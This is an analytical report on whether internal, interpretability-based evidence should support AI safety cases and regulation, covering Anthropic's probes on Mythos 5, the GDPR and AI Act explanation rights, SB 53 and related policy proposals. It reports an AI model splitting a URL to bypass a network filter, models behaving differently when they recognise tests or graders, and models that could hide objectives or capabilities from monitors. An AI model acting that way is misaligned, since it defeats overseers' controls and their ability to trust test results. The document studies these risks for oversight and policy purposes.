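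Sometimes a model's actions and the readings of its activations both contradict its written reasoning. Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. It wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into fragments the filter would not recognise. The autoencoder described the activations as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". The reading was apparently correct, but a reviewer could have concluded the same from the command itself.

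### Internal evidence in a safety case

OpenAI also said in September that safety cases should precede further frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Cases* requires a developer to argue separately that good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use. Evaluation awareness undermines that inference, because the model may be responding to the difference between the two.

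Suppose a developer claims that a model will not sabotage research inside the company. The evidence might be that it committed no sabotage in 1,000 tests. The developer must then argue that the tests represent real work. Internal evidence can support that argument if it shows that the model rarely recognises the tests, or that suppressing this recognition hardly changes its behaviour. The developer still needs the behavioural tests, since the internal evidence only helps show that their results apply to real work.

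A reviewer could accept this use of internal evidence without an explanation of the network, but would need to know how much recognition remained after suppression, whether the controls had smaller effects, and whether independent measures of recognition agreed. For the models here, the answers range from encouraging to poor. If they are poor, the developer could still limit the model's access or monitor its work, but the safety argument would then depend on those safeguards rather than on the model being trustworthy.

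The reviewer should also ask how the developer used the internal measurements. Anthropic ran probes throughout most of Mythos 5's later training and sometimes fixed problems they revealed, but it never rewarded the model directly for its probe scores. This restriction is sensible because a model trained to lower a probe's score might learn to avoid the pattern the probe detects without changing its behaviour, which would make the probe useless as evidence.

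### Measurements and explanations

As with the models that wrote vulnerable code, a probe score is a measurement, not an explanation. The autoencoder's descriptions sound more like explanations because they are sentences, but Anthropic warns that they can be false. Even an accurate description may show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that the model is reasoning about that concept or acting on it.

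Steering goes further because it shows that an internal change affects behaviour. But it doesn't show the steps between the steered direction and the model's decision, so nobody can use it to predict which requests the model will treat differently in real use.

Anthropic's study of "grader awareness" left part of a model's behaviour unexplained. During training on some programming tasks, an early variant of Mythos 5 often represented a grader internally without mentioning it. When researchers suppressed this representation, the model became less likely to advertise its good conduct or declare that it was following instructions, and it earned less reward. Recognition of a grader was therefore one cause of these habits. When the researchers then rewrote the tasks to look more like real use, the habits became less common but recognition of a grader fell only modestly, so something else about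 the tasks must also have contributed.

The Opus 4.6 card contains something close to an explanation, but for a much smaller fault. On one geometry problem, the model repeatedly worked out the correct answer, 24, and then wrote 48, which its training had mistakenly rewarded. Researchers traced the written answer back to an internal feature for saying "48", which was active while the model was still reading the problem. This accounts for the behaviour and suggests that it would also appear on other problems with wrong answers in the training data, where Anthropic did often find it. For misuse and sabotage, which matter far more to a release decision, Anthropic relied on test scores, internal readings and steering results. These gave it reasons to trust or distrust its tests, but no comparable explanation of why the model behaved well.

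## What laws and proposed standards require

Anthropic decided for itself what evidence it needed before releasing these models. Laws also require explanations, for two purposes. Some laws give a person disadvantaged by an automated decision the right to know the reason. Lucie, whose bank refused her a mortgage, could use such a law. Other laws require developers to provide evidence that a system is safe.

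### The reason owed to a person

An Austrian woman, whom the court papers call CK, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

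The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. It held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used, and the company can't refuse to provide it on the grounds that the calculation is complicated.

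A mathematical formula or a description of every step does not meet the requirement, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. An expert in the Vienna case had recommended giving CK the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over a year. This information might have helped someone check the agency's account, but CK could not have done much with the formula alone.

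The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how different data would have changed the result. A lender could do this even if it used a neural network that nobody understood. Suppose the network refuses Lucie, who earns €30,000. The lender reruns her application with higher incomes and finds that the network approves it at €34,000. This black-box evidence is true of the network whatever happens inside it. It doesn't show whether the network also penalises her postcode, but the lender could test that in the same way.

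The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible account that doesn't match the system, and Dun & Bradstreet's account apparently didn't match. A second model that only imitates the first, which Rudin warns about, could fail for the same reason. But a lender can check its account by rerunning the system, so the lender doesn't need to know what each part of the network does. National courts still have to decide in each case whether this kind of explanation is enough.

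If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling forbids laws that normally deny access in such cases, as Austria's did. This arrangement could also help in safety regulation, since an official can examine information that a developer has good reason to keep from the public.

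Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision rests on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or credit, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a research programme, published an opinion piece questioning how much this adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation. One answer is that Article 86 still applies when a person makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR right covers only decisions that a machine makes alone.

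The duty falls on the deployer, the bank or employer that uses the system. Many deployers buy their systems and never see the weights. A bank could comply by telling Lucie that the system scored her application 41 out of 100, that the bank requires 50, and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal because of two missed payments. This explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not what inside the system caused the score.

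The right to an explanation in Article 86 is meant to help people contest decisions. The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, stresses this purpose in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). Article 86 is a poor tool for preventing accidents because, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, it excludes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, where a failure could hurt many people.

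### Evidence that a system is safe

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The developer's instructions must describe each system's accuracy, its limits and the known circumstances that could create risks, all of which the developer can learn from tests. The instructions must also include information that helps to explain the output, but only "where applicable".

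Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the article sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be or how to check it. A developer could probably comply by supplying coloured maps of the image regions that influenced an answer, even though Rudin's example shows that such maps can look the same for a husky and a flute. Behavioural evidence therefore covers most of what these two articles require, and unverified explanations seem to be enough for the rest.

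Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them with standardised methods, including adversarial tests, and behavioural evidence is enough for these evaluations. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, for example, wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the code and California's law. OpenAI assigns models to risk tiers based on capability tests, experts' attempts to make the models misbehave, and outside evaluations. It treats the result of a single capability test as a minimum, since users may later get more out of the model. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this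 out. These are reasonable ways to allow for uncertainty without explaining the model, and the framework's chapter on assessing risk does not require evidence from the model's internals.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, the developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report a critical safety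 incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. The law does not specify what kind of evidence a risk assessment must contain, so behavioural tests are enough.

SB 53 could still make a developer's promise to gather internal evidence legally enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework promised to examine a model's activations before release and the developer failed to do so, California's Attorney General could sue. However, the developer could drop the promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. An earlier version of the bill, amended in the California State Assembly, would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The Legislature later cut the maximum penalty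 from $10 million to $1 million.

A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed the AI Act's dates when it took effect in July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows the amended text. The later dates below for high-risk systems come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the date for SB 53 comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

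| Provision | Is behavioural evidence enough? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Mostly, but users may also need help with interpreting outputs | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Mostly, but overseers must be able to interpret outputs | Same dates as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
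| EU code of practice | Yes | Voluntary, available since July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Since 1 January 2026 |

The original AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. But until Article 13 applies, a bank may have little information from the developer to use in its explanations.

### How one review graded 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu argue that rules like these presume evidence that nobody outside the developers can check. They reviewed 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the access that the accepted evidence assumes with the access that outside testers, such as AISI and the research organisation METR, routinely get. They used a scale with five levels:

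1. questions to the model
2. documents about it
3. some access to its internals, such as its activations
4. its full weights and training data
5. inspection by a state with legal powers

An instrument is green if testers already have the access it assumes, amber if they don't but a secure arrangement could provide it, and red if nobody yet provides such access at scale. The paper's full table has three reds: the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Elsewhere the paper counts four reds, apparently by including SB 1047 twice. Sixteen instruments are amber. Singapore's testing scheme is part green and part amber, because tests can measure most of what it calls for, and a United Nations resolution has no grade. Only four of the 21 instruments were checked against the original legal text.

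They consider behavioural evidence sufficient to measure bias, test robustness against specified inputs and show that a model has a particular ability, but not to show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A model that hides an objective throughout a test produces the same test results as one that has none. They also accept behavioural evidence for "narrow capability bounds" but not for "bounded catastrophic capability", and a limit on what a model knows about biological weapons could fall under either. Hubinger's case for fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task suggests that tests can often establish such a limit.

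Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, and they don't say in their paper whether the company sells interpretability tools or audits. If it does, the rules they favour would bring it customers. Readers can test their reasoning either way, and SB 53 is a good example because the authors explain how they graded it.

The red grade for SB 53 does not follow from the paper's own rule. The paper lists the same assumed evidence for SB 53 and Article 55, namely questions to the model and documents about it, yet it grades SB 53 red and Article 55 amber. The reason given for the red grade is that such evidence can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to establish this. It requires them to describe how they manage risk and to summarise their assessments, and an outsider can easily check whether they have published these things. The paper also wrongly says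 that SB 53 has no civil penalties. A diagram in the paper places SB 53's claims about catastrophic capability at a higher level of access, which would justify the red grade but contradicts the table. Applying the rule consistently to the evidence SB 53 accepts would probably give a grade of amber at worst.

Seth and Sankarapu's worry still holds after this correction. An outsider can confirm that a developer published a risk assessment but not that its conclusion is right. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer could therefore honestly report that its tests found no sign of a hidden objective, and the public might take this as proof that there was none. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that many rules may be designed to require a documented process instead of a proven result. SB 53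 fits that description well, but a law of this kind provides less assurance than its subject, catastrophic risk, might suggest.

### The internal evidence they propose

Seth and Sankarapu don't want to make internal evidence compulsory yet. They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer makes a claim that someone can test, for example that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal rates, the developer supplies three pieces of evidence:

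- A linear probe must detect from the activations whether a prompt calls for the refusal, with an AUC of at least 0.95.
- The developer must identify which parts of the network the refusals depend on, by replacing their activations with those from a different input. Disabling these parts must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training must show that the pattern or mechanism appeared during that training.

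An outside verifier repeats the work inside a secure computing environment that keeps the weights secret. Computing time is fixed in advance, perhaps at one day on a single high-end chip, and the verifier publishes the result even if the evidence fails. According to the proposal, this is feasible now for probes, and for smaller experiments of the second kind, on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The full procedure is not yet feasible for models with over 400 billion.

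The three pieces of evidence support each other, so a developer would find it harder to fake all three than to fake one. But refusing to help with weapons is a behaviour, which a tester can check by asking for help. The trial excludes claims that a set of test cases cannot settle, so it is hard to see how it would deal with "this model has no hidden objective", the kind of claim that motivated the review. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 could pass every part of the trial.

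The trial would still be worth running, because a law can't sensibly require internal evidence unless outsiders can reproduce it. Seth and Sankarapu say that if outsiders can't, governments should narrow the claims developers have to support. They would also reconsider their position if, over two or three years, behavioural tests routinely detected hidden objectives before release, or if internal evidence proved no better than good tests for distinguishing well-behaved models from deceptive ones.

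### The case for making understanding a condition of release

A regulator who sees a car protect its passengers in a 50 km/h crash can infer that it will also protect them at lower speeds, because under the laws of physics the forces will be smaller. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators can't make such inferences about neural networks, because no theory of cause and effect connects a network's test results to its behaviour on new inputs.

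In one example, a talking toy must refuse dangerous requests from children. In the regulator's tests, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help", and no safe request does. A toy that refuses every request containing "help" gets a perfect score, but it answers a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb".

This is a good argument for the evidential claim, but its conclusion that no number of tests can indicate how a network will behave is too strong. Testing the toy on a large random sample of what children say to it would limit the plausible failure rate, as long as children went on saying similar things. Stanovsky and colleagues don't ask for compulsory explanations either. For high-risk uses, they would require a person to oversee and answer for everything the AI suggests, and for other uses, warning labels. The oversight rule could start immediately, but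 it protects people only if the overseer can recognise a bad suggestion, and Stanovsky and colleagues worry that overseers will become a "rubber stamp".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for understanding how AI works in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He considered it unacceptable for people not to understand very powerful AI systems, and he feared such systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He hoped interpretability would become something like a medical scan that could reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. Amodei wanted developers to keep the scan largely separate from training so that it would remain an independent check.

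Yet Amodei opposed legally requiring such scans at that stage, because it was unclear what companies should have to do. He preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. SB 53, which became law five months later, requires disclosure of safety practices but does not mention interpretability.

Supporters of an earlier mandate can answer that the methods will stay immature as long as companies can release models without them. Hubinger raised this concern about behavioural tests. A mandate would also make inscrutable designs more expensive than readable ones, so it could change what developers build even if the first explanations were poor. Aviation partly supports this, because engineers plan aircraft software from the start so that they can trace each line to a requirement.

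### The case against a mandate

The most immediate problem is that requiring an explanation that reliably predicts behaviour in untested situations would amount to a ban, because companies could not meet that condition for any of today's large language models. Some people would welcome a ban, but they could argue for one openly. If regulators required less, they might have to accept explanations as unstable as the feature labels that Ladner and Althoff studied.

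Weak explanations can also create false confidence. Even Seth and Sankarapu warn that when a probe's result is successfully replicated, officials may take this as proof that the model has the property the probe was meant to detect. A probe can give the right answers without finding the part of the network that matters for safety. An official who had seen only a test record might be more cautious.

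Developers would also have a reason to look for explanations that pass, whether or not they are right. Suppose a regulator's check wrongly approves 10% of bad explanations. If a developer submits ten bad explanations and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that there may be many candidates to submit. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to register a single explanation before the check. It would be harder to stop a developer from training the model to look explicable. Seth and Sankarapu describe how a company might create an internal pattern that probes can easily detect but that does nothing to keep the model safe.

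Requiring explanations could also keep out systems that would have done more good than harm, an objection London raises about rejecting accurate but opaque medical systems. Developers would have to let verifiers work with commercially sensitive versions of their models, and would have less time and money for monitoring models or restricting what they can do. Those safeguards can protect people even from a model that nobody understands. Seth and Sankarapu reply that safeguards limit harm only while they hold, whereas internal evidence concerns the model itself. That is true, but a regulator whose aim is to prevent harm may need only the safeguards, provided there is good evidence that they will hold.

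### Requirements that tighten with capability

Both sides can accept a requirement that becomes stricter as models become more capable, such as the one Hubinger proposed. Amodei wanted reliable scans before the most powerful models arrived, even though he opposed requiring them in 2025. Seth and Sankarapu want a voluntary trial first and hope that by 2028 a developer's submission under Article 55 could include a verifier's certificate. Someone who objects mainly that the methods are immature has no reason to oppose a requirement that begins only when the methods work. Stanovsky and colleagues would vary the rules by how people use a system rather than by how capable it is.

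Existing rules require more for larger models, and OpenAI's framework suggests where a requirement for internal evidence might begin. Its highest tier for loss of control describes a model so stealthy that people can't reliably tell whether it is evading their control, even by monitoring its behaviour and written reasoning. A clean record would be weak evidence that such a model is safe, so even someone who thinks tests are enough today could agree that it needs other evidence. OpenAI says most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory and may change substantially.

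The two sides would probably still disagree about what to do if a model reached this level before interpretability was ready. A strict rule would forbid its release. A more flexible one would let the developer show that the safeguards would hold whatever the model did, as aviation engineers do when they put a guard around a learned component. This would be much harder to show for a model that can find weaknesses in the safeguards than for one that steers an aircraft within a block of airspace.

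Under either rule, testers would have to notice that the model had reached the threshold, and a model that can evade monitoring might also be able to hide its capabilities. If fine-tuning could not settle whether the model had reached the threshold, a regulator could follow OpenAI's practice and assume that it had. The developer would then have to find evidence that it had not.
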